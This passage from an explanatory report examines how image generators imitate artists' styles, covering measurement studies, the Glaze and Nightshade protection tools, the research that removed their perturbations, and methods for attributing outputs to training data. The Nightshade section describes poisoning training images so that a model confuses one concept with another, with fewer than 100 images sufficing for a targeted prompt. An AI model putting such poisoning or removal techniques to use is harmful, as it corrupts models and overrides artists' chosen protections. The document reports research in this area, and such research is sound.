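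Casper and colleagues also compared pictures directly. For 63 of the 70 artists, a real work was significantly closer to imitations of that artist than to imitations of the others. But when they paired artists with real works at random, about 16 of the 70 comparisons were still significant. A sound test would produce far fewer, so the count of 63 is probably too high.

Moayeri and colleagues built ArtSavant, a tool that judges sets of pictures against real art. They intend it to help people argue about style in disputes, although US copyright law does not currently protect style. Its reference collection has about 91,000 works by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works on WikiArt. One component, DeepMatch, is a small classifier trained on CLIP image embeddings of 80 percent of the works. On the rest, it identified the right artist for 72.8 percent of individual works. The researchers counted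 an artist as recognised if DeepMatch correctly identified at least half of that artist's test works. By this rule it recognised 89.3 percent of the artists, which they take as evidence that most have a unique style. But CLIP's embeddings also reflect subject matter, so DeepMatch may recognise some artists by what they painted rather than how they painted it.

The other component, TagMatch, is less accurate, but a person can check why it chose an artist. It labels each work using a vocabulary of 260 terms that covers 16 aspects of art, such as medium, colour and shape. It then finds combinations of terms that recur in at least three works by one artist and are rare among other artists. It attributes a new set of pictures to the artist whose works share the set's rarest combinations. TagMatch ranked the right artist first in 61.6 percent of cases and among the top five in 82.5 percent.

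To measure imitation, the researchers prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and another open model, OpenJourney, with the titles of each artist's works and the artist's name. On average, DeepMatch assigned at least half of the pictures to the intended artist for 20.2 percent of the 372 artists. The researchers consider these artists at risk. For 26 percent of the artists, it assigned fewer than 5 percent of the pictures to them. For sixteen artists, the share was above 75 percent. They include Van Gogh, Monet, Renoir and Jacek Yerka, who is still alive.

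The 81 percent and 20 percent figures can both be right because the studies measured imitation differently. Casper and colleagues counted pictures individually, chose artists present in the training data and relied on CLIP's associations with each name. Moayeri and colleagues required half of an artist's pictures to pass a classifier trained on real works.

### Newer models and longer prompts

All of these models date from 2022, and some newer ones respond less to artists' names. Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, tried Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX for a study of 110 artists but left both out because an artist's name often had little or no effect on the style, even in a simple prompt. They suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data. *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (2025) likewise reports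 that Stable Diffusion imitates Van Gogh better than FLUX and F-Lite in most cases.

Su and colleagues note that a model that does not respond to an artist's name may still produce the style if the user describes it. A lower match rate for names therefore does not mean that the model can no longer produce the style. These figures also do not cover models fine-tuned on one artist, such as the one Kalu trained on Mengert's illustrations. Moayeri and colleagues consider such fine-tuning much more threatening.

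Where names do work, their effect depends on the rest of the prompt. Su and colleagues generated pictures from the same prompt with and without an artist's name and measured how similar they were using CLIP. With SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, the average similarity was 0.571 for simple prompts and 0.738 for complex ones, so the name changed the picture less when the prompt was complex. Each additional artist's name had a smaller effect than the one before. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from Midjourney users, 14.7 percent named one artist and 10.8 percent named several.

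### How many pictures imitation takes

*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) defines the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training images from which a model can recognisably imitate a style or a face. Finding it directly would mean training a series of models with different numbers of an artist's works in the training data, which the paper estimates could cost about $10 million for a single artist.

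Instead, they compared many artists within one existing model. For each of 400 classical and 400 modern styles, they searched the training captions for the name and used CSD to discard images that did not show the style. They then generated 1,000 pictures per style and used CSD to score their similarity to the training images. They sorted the styles by number of training images and used a statistical method to find the point at which the scores jumped.

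| Styles | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 112 images | 185 images |
| Modern | 198 images | 241 images |

The illustrator in the invented example, with 200 different pictures, would be near the threshold. An art expert rated pictures in 20 of the styles, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with the CSD scores. This is reassuring, but only one expert gave ratings.

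The method has to assume that a model imitates an artist with 50 training images as well as it would imitate a more famous artist with only 50, and that every image contributes equally to what the model learns. Neither assumption is certain. For example, famous artists may also have more imitators in the training data, which would help a model learn their styles.

The threshold applies to a model's original training. Fine-tuning takes far fewer pictures (Kalu used 32), but Stable Diffusion had already trained on a great deal of other art. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024), originally titled *Art-Free Generative Models*, tested whether that exposure was necessary by training a model on about 9 million photographs. The researchers filtered out paintings, drawings and other art, although a manual check of 10,000 images still found 71 containing some art, more than half of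 it sculpture. They also chose a text encoder that had never trained on images.

They then fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. In a user study, 76.2 percent of participants thought the results matched the artist's style better than pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. But prior exposure to art still helped, as participants chose the photograph-trained model only 31.5 percent of the time when the alternative was a stronger style-transfer method that used Stable Diffusion.

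The model's average CSD score was 0.34, which would count as no style match under the 0.5 rule. But in Frochte's collection, the median similarity between two genuine works by Gustave Doré is only 0.263. A fixed cut-off therefore works poorly across studies.

Ren and colleagues also used an approximate attribution method to look for the training images that contributed most to particular outputs. For a picture in Picasso's style, the top five images all came from the small set of paintings. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were ordinary photographs. The researchers suggest that patterns in photographs may already provide a foundation for visual style. The rankings are only weak evidence of this, because the method relies on similarity between images.

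The researchers trained the model on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the results. He said, "I see me in them, yes, very strongly", though he found the compositions weak. These results show that a developer can build a useful image model without collecting art. But keeping an artist's work out of the original training does little to protect the style, since anyone with a few of the pictures can add it later.

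### Prose and music

In prose, style can be measured by how accurately a language model trained on one author's work predicts other text. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate copy of a small language model, GPT-2, from scratch on each of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. The method also supported the view that R. P. Thompson, not L. Frank Baum, wrote the 15th *Oz* book.

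Results vary with the author being imitated. In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025), models fine-tuned on novelists such as Dickens and Austen produced sentences with those novelists' distinctive patterns, according to a classifier trained on the real novels. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that language models still struggled to imitate everyday writers from samples of their work. One of its measures was imperfect, matching genuine texts to their own author's profile in only 69.1 to 81.9 percent of cases. Newer models may do better.

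For music, Moayeri and colleagues cite only anecdotal evidence, such as a 2023 hit that imitated Drake and the Weeknd.

### Shared styles, missing works and imitators

Some human artists are hard to tell apart. DeepMatch failed to recognise 10.7 percent of the 372 artists. Moayeri and colleagues found the work of Jamie Wyeth indistinguishable from that of his father, Andrew, so a model that imitates one also imitates the other. The researchers therefore propose a stricter test, in which generated pictures must be closer to an artist's work than any other artist's pictures are. For each artist, they removed the most similar other artist from the reference collection, retrained the classifier and ran the removed works through it. In three cases, the classifier matched the removed works to the artist they resembled. Whenever it had matched generated pictures to an artist, its confidence was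 higher than for the removed works.

A style can also belong to a school or a workshop. About 10 percent of the works in Frochte's collection have a label such as "workshop" or "after the artist", which means that other people may have painted some or all of the picture. Leaving these works out reduced the number of negative gaps only from 18 to 15 among 80 artists. Artists of one tradition still overlapped with every correction and all four encoders that Frochte tried. So a match may support the claim that a picture is impressionist but not that it imitates Sisley. In an animation studio where dozens of people draw in a house style, no single employee could show that the style was theirs alone, so it makes more sense to test for the studio's style, which Frochte's method allows.

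An artist's name may appear in many captions even if few of the artist's works are in the training data. Verma and colleagues found that, on average, only 60 percent of the images whose captions mentioned a style or a person showed it. The rest might be portraits of the artist or photographs of an exhibition. Including the name in a prompt could then change the output without bringing it closer to the artist's work. Even some of the random names in Casper and colleagues' experiment led to pictures that CLIP could match to the name. Caption counts can also be too low. Verma and colleagues found 19 images for the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa".

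A model can even learn a style from imitators alone. If it produced output B after training on the illustrator's 20 imitators but none of her own pictures, CSD, IntroStyle and ArtSavant would still match the output to her, because they compare it with her works and use no information about the training data. The imitations can also come from other generative models. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) notes that these models' outputs can carry over human-made styles from their training data. A model trained on generated pictures may therefore learn an artist's style even if its developer excluded that artist's work, and only methods that trace influence could show where the style came from.

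## Glaze and Nightshade, the tools artists use against training

An illustrator can keep others from fine-tuning a model on her pictures by not posting them online, but illustrators find work by posting their pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,156 artists for *Glaze*, and over 95 percent of them posted their art online. Of those, 53 percent had already reduced or removed their online art or expected to, and more than half of that group thought this would significantly affect their careers.

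Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from the same group at the University of Chicago, let artists post altered copies of their work. Each program adds a protective perturbation, a small change that is hard for people to see and is meant to mislead a model trained on the image. Glaze is supposed to make the model learn the wrong style, and Nightshade to make it confuse one subject with another. People have downloaded the two programs more than 8.8 million times, according to LightShed, a research project that later tested both.

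### How Glaze changes the style

Stable Diffusion learns from a compressed version of each training picture, made up of numbers called features. Glaze looks for a change to the pixels that people barely notice but that shifts these features a long way. Earlier programs used the same idea to hide faces from recognition software. Shan and colleagues tried two of these programs on art, and neither prevented imitation, even when the changes were clearly visible. An image generator's features record objects, positions and colours as well as style, and the older programs spread the small change they were allowed across all of these.

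Glaze has to concentrate the change on style, although nobody has a formula that separates style from the rest of a picture. It gets around this with style transfer. The program first picks a target style at random from a set of candidates that are reasonably far from the artist's own. A generative model then repaints the artist's picture x in that style, keeping the subject and the layout. Nobody publishes the repainted picture t. It serves only as a target for the last step, in which the program searches for the perturbation δ that solves

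minimise distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(t)), subject to visible change < p

where Φ stands for the part of the model that extracts features. In words, the altered picture should have features as close as possible to those of the repainted one while still looking like the original. Since x and t show the same subject, most of the difference between their features comes from style, and so the perturbation mainly affects style.

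Glaze measures visible change with LPIPS, a score designed to reflect how different two images look to people. The researchers set the limit on this change, p, at 0.05, and Glaze enforces it through a penalty, α · max(LPIPS − p, 0), which is zero as long as the change stays within the limit. Glaze took an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

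Suppose the illustrator applies Glaze to all 200 of her pictures, with Van Gogh's oil paintings as the target. Someone then fine-tunes a model on them, as Kalu did with Mengert's work, and asks for a new scene in her style. If Glaze works, output B mixes her style with thick oil brushstrokes. The shift need not be complete, because a half-right imitation is of little use to someone who wants her style.

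### How well Glaze worked in its first tests

Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on works by 195 historical artists and four living ones, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces. They then showed artists four imitations next to four originals and asked how successful the protection had been. This test covered 13 of the imitated artists, and at least 10 people rated each case. The table gives the share who answered "successful" or "very successful".

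| Condition | Rated successful |
|---|---|
| No Glaze | 4.6% |
| Glaze on every picture | 93.3% |
| Glaze, with a commercial imitation service doing the training | over 92.1% |
| Glaze computed with a different feature extractor from the imitator's | over 90.2% |
| Glaze on only a quarter of the pictures | 87.2% |
| Glaze against the most effective countermeasure tested | over 85.3% |

The ratings do not show how often the model learned the target style, because artists also counted the protection as successful when the imitation was simply a bad picture, and some countermeasures damaged the pictures badly.

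More than 92 percent of the surveyed artists were willing to post work with a perturbation of 0.05, and about a third would accept 0.2, which is plainly visible. The changes show most on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. The artist Zakuga described them to Scientific American as a "necessary sacrifice".

Glaze does little to protect a style that a model has already learned. On its website, the Glaze team warns that the program is less effective, or not effective at all, for impressionism, Van Gogh and popular kinds of anime. Glaze also can't protect the unglazed copies of pictures that other people have already downloaded.

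### How Nightshade changes the subject

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) solves almost the same problem with a different target. If x is a picture of a dog, t is a picture of something else, such as a cat. The altered picture still looks like a dog and has an accurate caption, so a person checking the pair would see nothing wrong. But its features are close to those of a cat. A model that trains on enough such pictures starts to produce cats when a user asks for dogs. The limit on visible change is 0.07, slightly looser than in Glaze.

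Earlier data poisoning attacks typically needed poisoned examples to make up nearly 20 percent of the training set, which would be impossible with billions of images. Nightshade needs far fewer because it attacks one concept at a time, and even a huge collection usually has only thousands of pictures related to any one concept. Fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to control what SDXL produced for a targeted prompt. The researchers obtained this result by training an existing model further, so poisoning a model trained from scratch on billions of images may take more.

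The damage from Nightshade spread to related words. After the researchers poisoned "dog", prompts for a puppy, a husky or a wolf also produced incorrect images. Poisoning many unrelated concepts at once made the model worse at producing images of any kind.

Glaze is for an artist who fears that someone will fine-tune a model on her pictures in particular. Nightshade does not protect her style in this way, and a few of her pictures would hardly affect a large model. It depends on many people poisoning the same concepts, and it is aimed at developers who collect pictures without permission.

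### Tests by other researchers

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar programs, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated new ones from 10 prompts. Five people compared each new picture with one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work, judging style and quality separately. The success rate of an imitation is the share of judgements in which they preferred the picture made from protected work. A rate of 50 percent means the protection has no effect, and a rate near 0 percent means it works almost perfectly.

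Glaze did worse than expected even before Hönig and colleagues tried to defeat it. When they used a standard fine-tuning program, people preferred imitations made from glazed pictures to those made from unprotected ones about 30 percent of the time. The original Glaze study implies a figure of at most 10 percent, because an imitation from glazed work could be preferred only if it succeeded, which happened 6 percent of the time, or if the one from unprotected work failed, which happened 4 percent of the time. They attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning set-up, which artists cannot control.

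The researchers then applied four countermeasures, most assembled from existing tools. The best one had a median success rate above 40 percent against all three programs. When they kept whichever of the four results people liked best for each prompt, imitations from protected work did better than those from unprotected work. This comparison favours the imitator, who gets four attempts against one, but a real imitator could also try several methods and keep the best result.

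*A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), by the Glaze team, reported several limitations in an earlier countermeasure, including weak results for artists who were not already famous. That objection does not apply to the study by Hönig and colleagues, in which the best countermeasure succeeded 43.5 percent of the time for contemporary artists and 42.2 percent for historical ones. A more serious limitation is that the judges were online workers rather than artists. Most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study of the programs' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary viewers matter too, since they may be the customers an artist loses.

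The user study tested Glaze 1.1.1. Version 2.0 came out after the study, and Hönig and colleagues found that it did not stop their methods either. The Glaze team then released version 2.1 specifically to counter those methods.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) examined whether software can recognise protected pictures. Their system detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. It could also remove the perturbations, and a single model could recognise images from several protection programs.

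Detection matters more for Nightshade than for Glaze. A developer with two billion pictures can do without the poisoned ones, but someone who wants to copy one illustrator needs her pictures and gains little from knowing that she has glazed them. Shan and colleagues had already argued in the Nightshade paper that a developer who filters out poisoned images has in effect stopped training on the work of people who object. That argument does not apply to a developer who removes the poison and trains on the pictures anyway.

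By February 2026, removing the perturbations no longer required specialised software. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) used five general-purpose models that turn one picture into another, including a commercial model from OpenAI. In eight case studies covering six protection schemes, these models removed the perturbations without being adapted to the scheme. They also did better than the specialised methods in the four case studies that compared them, and the more advanced models did best.

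For style imitation, Pleimling and colleagues tested Mist rather than Glaze, so their results apply to Glaze only by analogy, though a fairly close one, since both programs shift the features that Stable Diffusion extracts. They also redesigned the perturbations in two of the protection schemes to withstand the removal method, but the same models still removed them. If that holds more generally, updating a protection program after each new attack will become harder as image models improve.

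### Deterrence and reliable protection

The developers never promised permanent protection. They warn in the first Glaze paper that a future countermeasure might expose pictures that artists had already protected, and their website says Glaze "is not a permanent solution". But both sources make strong claims about how well Glaze works now. The website says, for example, that screenshots, cropping, compression and added noise do not break it. Hönig and colleagues' results conflict more with these claims than with the warnings about the future.

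In their reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team confirmed that the best countermeasure had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. They found that the countermeasure often removed the artist's own detail along with the perturbation, especially in faces and in textured or high-contrast work. Glaze gave the least protection to pictures with smooth, flat colours. The team disagreed with Hönig and colleagues about whether an imperfect program is worth having. They compared Glaze to spam filters and antivirus software, which remain useful although attackers keep finding ways past them, and said that artists would update the program and glaze their pictures again.

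Updating Glaze is less effective than updating a spam filter, which only has to stop new messages. A new version of Glaze protects new uploads, but an imitator may have saved the older files or can find them in an internet archive. Hönig and colleagues therefore argue that the artist is always at a disadvantage, since she has to act first and the imitator can choose a method later.

Whether Glaze leaves an artist better or worse off depends partly on what she would do without it. If she would post her pictures anyway, she loses only some image quality and a few minutes per picture, even if the protection is weak. If she posts them only because she trusts Glaze, a later countermeasure leaves her more exposed than if she had kept them offline. The survey suggests that both kinds of artist exist, but no one has measured how many changed what they post because of Glaze. Phillip Rieger, who worked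 on LightShed, told Fast Company Middle East that people "shouldn't trust blindly to these tools".

Nightshade's developers want "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until licensing becomes a viable alternative, according to *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024). Axios' *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023) reports that Ben Zhao, one of the developers, had already conceded that AI companies would look for fixes and start a "cat and mouse" game.

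The two sides would accept different evidence of success. For Hönig and colleagues, a protection succeeds if it holds for every artist against an imitator who knows about it and adapts. All three programs failed that test. The programs' developers aim to make unauthorised training more expensive, even if some people get around the protection. Evidence of success would then be an AI company that spent more on cleaning data, dropped protected pictures or bought licences because of the programs. Experiments that compare images or count detections cannot show whether this has happened.

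A rough calculation suggests that checking and cleaning pictures would be a moderate burden for a large company. At one second per picture, two billion pictures would take one processor about 63 years, or 1,000 processors about 23 days. Someone fine-tuning a model on 30 pictures would wait only 30 seconds. The extra work is therefore more likely to deter careless mass collection than someone determined to imitate one artist, the case Glaze was made for.

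As of November 2026, the latest version of Glaze was 2.2, according to the project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*. The announcement mentions support for new Nvidia graphics cards but no change in the protection.

### How far the programs separate style from subject

Glaze provides some evidence that a model can learn what an artist draws without learning how she draws it. Shan and colleagues used captioning software to describe the glazed pictures before fine-tuning, and it still identified the subjects correctly. The perturbation had changed stylistic features enough to disrupt imitation, but a mountain range was still recognisable. Nightshade instead changes the subject a model draws, for example by making it produce a cat when prompted for a "dog".

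The separation between style and subject is only partial. Nightshade can also target the name of a style, and when the researchers poisoned "fantasy art", the damage spread to prompts for a dragon and for paintings by Michael Whelan, a fantasy illustrator. A dragon is a subject, but it appears in so many fantasy pictures that the model had learned to associate it with the style. In Hönig and colleagues' study, people's judgements of style and of general quality were very similar in every condition. The protections tested often made pictures worse overall rather than simply replacing one style with another.

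Glaze's working definition of style is whatever changes when a particular program repaints a picture, and a different program might change something else. Glaze's success in the first tests shows that this definition captures features that imitation depends on, but it may not capture everything an art critic would include.

### Perturbations as evidence of use

Neither program can prove that a developer used a particular work. If a model draws cats when asked for dogs, someone has probably poisoned its training data, but thousands of people may have uploaded poisoned pictures of dogs. If a model responds to the illustrator's name with thick brushstrokes, it may have trained on her glazed pictures, or it may never have learned her style.

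Successful protection can even make her claim harder to support. Suppose a model trains on her 200 glazed pictures and its version of output B looks nothing like her work. Her pictures influenced that output, but it would score low on a measure of style similarity, so a scheme that paid artists according to likeness would pay her nothing.

Other researchers have designed marks meant to leave a detectable trace in any model that trains on them. SIREN, one of the schemes that Pleimling and colleagues tested, adds a perturbation to pictures so that their owner can tell if someone has used them to fine-tune an image model. The mark must survive the fine-tuning, whereas Glaze has to disrupt it. The experiment with watermarked music showed that the approach can also work for sound.

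If the illustrator found a mark of this kind, added to her own files, in a model's outputs, she would have evidence that the model had trained on those files, even if the developer kept the training set secret. That is less than attribution requires, because she would still not know how much the files contributed to output B. The mark also would not show that the model had learned her style from her 20 imitators, whose pictures do not carry it. As with Glaze, she would have to add the mark before anyone collected the pictures. Pleimling and colleagues' image models removed SIREN's marks too, so the absence of a mark does not show that a developer left the work out.

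## Resemblance to a work and influence by a work

Nobody can tell by looking at the pictures how much the illustrator's files influenced output B, because resemblance and influence can each occur without the other.

A search for the most similar work always returns a result, whether or not that work had any influence. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that ranks training images by their similarity to a generated picture. The method works without access to the model, so it gives the same ranking for every model trained on those images. The paper acknowledges that the method would also work on a picture made by a human artist or a natural process. Given a photograph of a sunset, it could return a list of paintings even though none of them affected how the sunset looked.

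Such a search can also miss works that influenced the output. The model may have learned to draw the bent arm in output B from sports photographs, but a search for similar images would probably return other illustrations.

### Leaving works out of training

The usual definition of influence compares two models. Let s(y; D) be a score for how well a model trained on the data D accounts for an output y, such as the logarithm of the probability it gives to y. The influence of a group of works G is then

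influence of G on y = s(y; D) − s(y; D without G)

A positive number means the model accounts for y better because it trained on G. The comparison is called leave-one-out if G is a single work, and leave-one-group-out if G is a larger set, such as an artist's catalogue. Exact probabilities take a lot of computation for diffusion models, so *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower bound based on the model's errors in estimating noise.

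Everything except G should stay the same, but training involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) removed clusters of images from the training data of flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. The most influential cluster for an output was the same across training runs with different random numbers only 25 percent of the time, compared with 8.33 percent for random guesses. A single retrained model is weak evidence, so researchers average over several.

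The definition also leaves open three choices, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*: which behaviour to score, what change to make to the training data, and how the model trains after the change. They tested these on a simple image classifier for which they could compute the effects accurately, and found that changing any one of them could alter the ranking of training examples. For instance, removing an example gave a different ranking from giving it extra weight. Two methods can therefore give different answers about which picture mattered most without either being wrong.

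Li and colleagues also show that a similarity score equals influence in one artificial case, that of a single small training step that adjusts only the model's last layer and ignores the example's label. The illustrator instead wants to know what the model would have done if it had never trained on her work.

Murata and colleagues measured how often the group of training images that most resembles a generated picture is also the group that influenced it most. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 artistic styles, then repeated the fine-tuning 16 times, leaving out a different style each time. For 320 generated pictures, they compared the most influential style with the style whose images were most similar as measured by CLIP. The two matched in 33.8 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent for guessing among 16 styles. For the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, they matched in 66.2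 percent. Resemblance is therefore a useful clue to influence, but for styles it was usually wrong. Some of these mismatches may be due to chance in training.

### Duplicates and substitutes

The table applies the definition to the illustrator, using invented scores from 0 to 100. Her 20 imitators are in the training set.

| Output | Works removed | Score | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (copy of the poster) | None | 90 | |
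| A | One copy of the poster | 89.9 | 0.1 |
| A | All 100 copies | 2 | 88 |
| B (new scene in her style) | None | 60 | |
| B | One of her 200 pictures | 59.9 | 0.1 |
| B | All 200 of her pictures | 50 | 10 |
| B | The imitators' pictures | 56 | 4 |
| B | Her pictures and the imitators' | 10 | 50 |

Removing one of the 100 copies of the poster barely changes output A, because 99 remain. Removing all 100 stops the model from reproducing the poster. The influences measured by removing each copy separately add up to only 10 points, compared with 88 points when all the copies are removed together.

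Removing one of her pictures barely affects output B either, in this case because the style is spread over all 200. Even removing all 200 leaves a score of 50, because the model can learn most of the style from her imitators. Without the imitators' work in the training set, the score would have started at 56, and removing her pictures would have reduced it to 10, ending the imitation.

The influence of a single work can therefore be close to zero for both a near-perfect copy and a successful imitation. Measuring influence requires choosing what to remove from the training data. For output A, the natural group to remove is every copy of the poster, including crops and photographs of it. For output B, removing her catalogue tests whether the model needed her pictures, while removing the imitators' work as well tests whether it needed any examples of the style.

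In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) observed the effect of duplicates in real models. They fine-tuned a small language model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-answer records. Of these, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 came in families of five, each with an original answer and four versions with one token changed. For each record, the researchers compared the average loss of the models trained on it with the average loss of the models not trained on it.

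Leaving out a record raised the loss on it by an average of 1.41 if it was unique, but by only 0.50 if it belonged to a family. Yet the models reproduced the family answers more closely, with an overlap score of 0.363 against 0.070 for the unique ones. Leave-one-out made the family records look less important, even though they were easier to extract. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found a similar pattern in web text, where near-duplicates were still easy to find among the low-scoring examples after a filter had removed many of them.

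### Removing every artist in turn

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested removal on a much larger scale. Retraining a model once for every artist would have been impractical, so they built each image generator from many separate diffusion models and averaged their predictions. They trained a different combination of these models on each artist's work. To remove an artist, they switched off every model that had trained on that artist's work.

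If each artist is assigned two of four components, there are six possible pairs. No two artists share the same pair, so switching off one artist's pair never removes another artist completely. With ten of 20 components per artist, there are 184,756 combinations, so a modest number of components can serve a large collection.

Dai and Gifford built 24 such generators, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. For each output, they removed each image, person or artist in turn, generated the picture again from the same random noise, and recorded the largest change. This change tended to be smaller in generators trained on more images. In a generator trained on 1,336 artworks, the training image closest to one output was a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's work changed the output significantly. In a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, the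 closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the output largely unchanged.

In tests on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, the change shrank as the collection grew, even when the researchers removed the same share each time. This suggests that the change doesn't shrink only because one artist makes up a smaller share of a larger collection.

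They conclude that it is practically impossible to attribute the outputs of today's diffusion models to a single image, person or artist. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if removing an item does not change the output, the item did not affect it. Output A is a counterexample, because removing any one copy of the poster makes no difference, yet the copies together are plainly the source. Removing items one at a time can show that no single item was necessary, but it cannot rule out that they contributed.

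Dai and Gifford's paper is more careful on this point. They write that their results do not rule out attribution to larger groups, and that even a very large model can produce a copy whose source is identifiable. They suspect that outputs become harder to attribute because large collections contain the same features many times. If so, removing duplicates from the training data might make attribution easier. Paul Melcher, who works in image licensing, makes the related point in Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources* that deleting a file does not delete the work if the collection also contains reproductions, crops and descriptions of it.

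The evidence on artists is also limited. Only two of the 24 generators treated each artist's work as a unit, and commercial models train on up to about a billion images. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) points out that switching off components leaves a smaller generator than retraining without the artist would. Dai and Gifford confirmed the trend by retraining ordinary models from scratch, but only on a small scale, using the pictures of digits and clothing.

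### What resemblance search is good for

Dai and Gifford also tested the common practice of attributing an output to the most similar training image. They removed that image, or all of that artist's or person's images when they treated those as a unit, and generated the picture again. If the removed material was still the closest match, it could not have been the cause. Suppose this happens in 72 of 100 cases. Chance can also change the closest match, so they ran the same test with randomly chosen material removed. If the match then stays the same in 90 of 100 cases, the estimated rate of false attributions is 72/90, or 80 percent. In their experiments, the rate rose with the size of the training set.

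A near duplicate such as output A is different, because its details are too specific to be a coincidence. For other outputs, a search for similar works can quickly find candidates, which someone can then test by removing them from the training data.

Similarity search results can also be useful when nobody claims that the matched works influenced the output. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024), in *Exploring Musical Roots*, searched 5 million clips from a music generator's training data for those most similar to a given piece of audio. The rankings largely agreed with human listeners' judgements, according to *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*. Barnett and colleagues hope to help people move "from ignorant appropriation to informed creation".

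A musician could use a list of similar training songs to notice that a generated melody is uncomfortably close to an existing one, or to discover and credit people who make similar music. The list cannot establish that the songs influenced the output, so "similar songs" would be a more accurate label than "influences". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with text. Its system retrieves training documents that the model represents as similar to an output, and the paper states that it does not claim causation.

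### From influence to credit

Someone who thinks the illustrator's influence on output B earns her credit for it might argue as follows:

1. The model would have been less likely to produce output B without her pictures.
2. The size of that difference is her pictures' contribution to the output.
3. What the pictures contributed was her own creation.
4. People deserve credit in proportion to what their own creations contribute.
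5. The illustrator therefore deserves credit for output B in proportion to her influence.

Retraining can test the first premise. Substitutes are a problem for the second. The illustrator's influence is 10 with the imitators in the training set and would be 46 without them, so she appears to have contributed less because other people copied her. One reply is that a supplier whom others can easily replace also earns less in a market. That may be a reasonable basis for pricing training data, but people usually give credit for what someone did, even if somebody else could have done it.

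Removing her files from the training set also leaves her imitators' pictures in place. Those pictures would have looked different if she had never worked as an illustrator. No experiment on the training set can measure that part of her influence.

Giving credit in proportion to influence also requires that separate influences add up to the combined influence. The illustrator's influence is 10 and the imitators' is 4, but their combined influence is 50, which leaves 36 points that belong to neither alone. Murata and colleagues note that the effects of groups generally do not add up, because groups interact through what the model learns from them jointly. Influence can also be negative. Meeus and colleagues found records that made a model worse at predicting other records, and a strictly proportional rule would charge the people who wrote them.

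The third premise is doubtful if the style draws on earlier work. Suppose the illustrator took her flat colours and heavy outlines from 19th-century posters, now in the public domain. If the training set contains those posters, they act as substitutes for her work and reduce her measured influence. If it doesn't, she gets credit for features that other people invented. Her share therefore depends partly on which old posters the developer happened to collect.

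The fourth premise is a moral claim, and the law need not follow it. In *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance* (2026), the musicologist Brian McBrearty calls paying artists according to such scores "nonsensical" from a copyright standpoint, but adds that this may not matter. Companies and artists can agree to pay for influence even where copyright does not require it.

### The Shapley value

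The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a rule for dividing the result of joint work when contributions do not add up. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time. Each receives the improvement that occurs when they join, averaged over every possible order:

share of i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of contributors who joined before i, and v(S) is the score of a model trained only on their works.

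Suppose the whole training set comes from a photographer, the illustrator and one imitator. The model learns to draw people and objects from the photographer's pictures, and without them the score for output B is 0. With only those pictures, the score is 10. Adding just the illustrator's work raises it to 56, adding just the imitator's raises it to 50, and adding both raises it to 60.

| Order of joining | Photographer | Illustrator | Imitator |
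|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer, illustrator, imitator | 10 | 46 | 4 |
| Photographer, imitator, illustrator | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Illustrator, photographer, imitator | 56 | 0 | 4 |
| Illustrator, imitator, photographer | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitator, photographer, illustrator | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Imitator, illustrator, photographer | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **41** | **11** | **8** |

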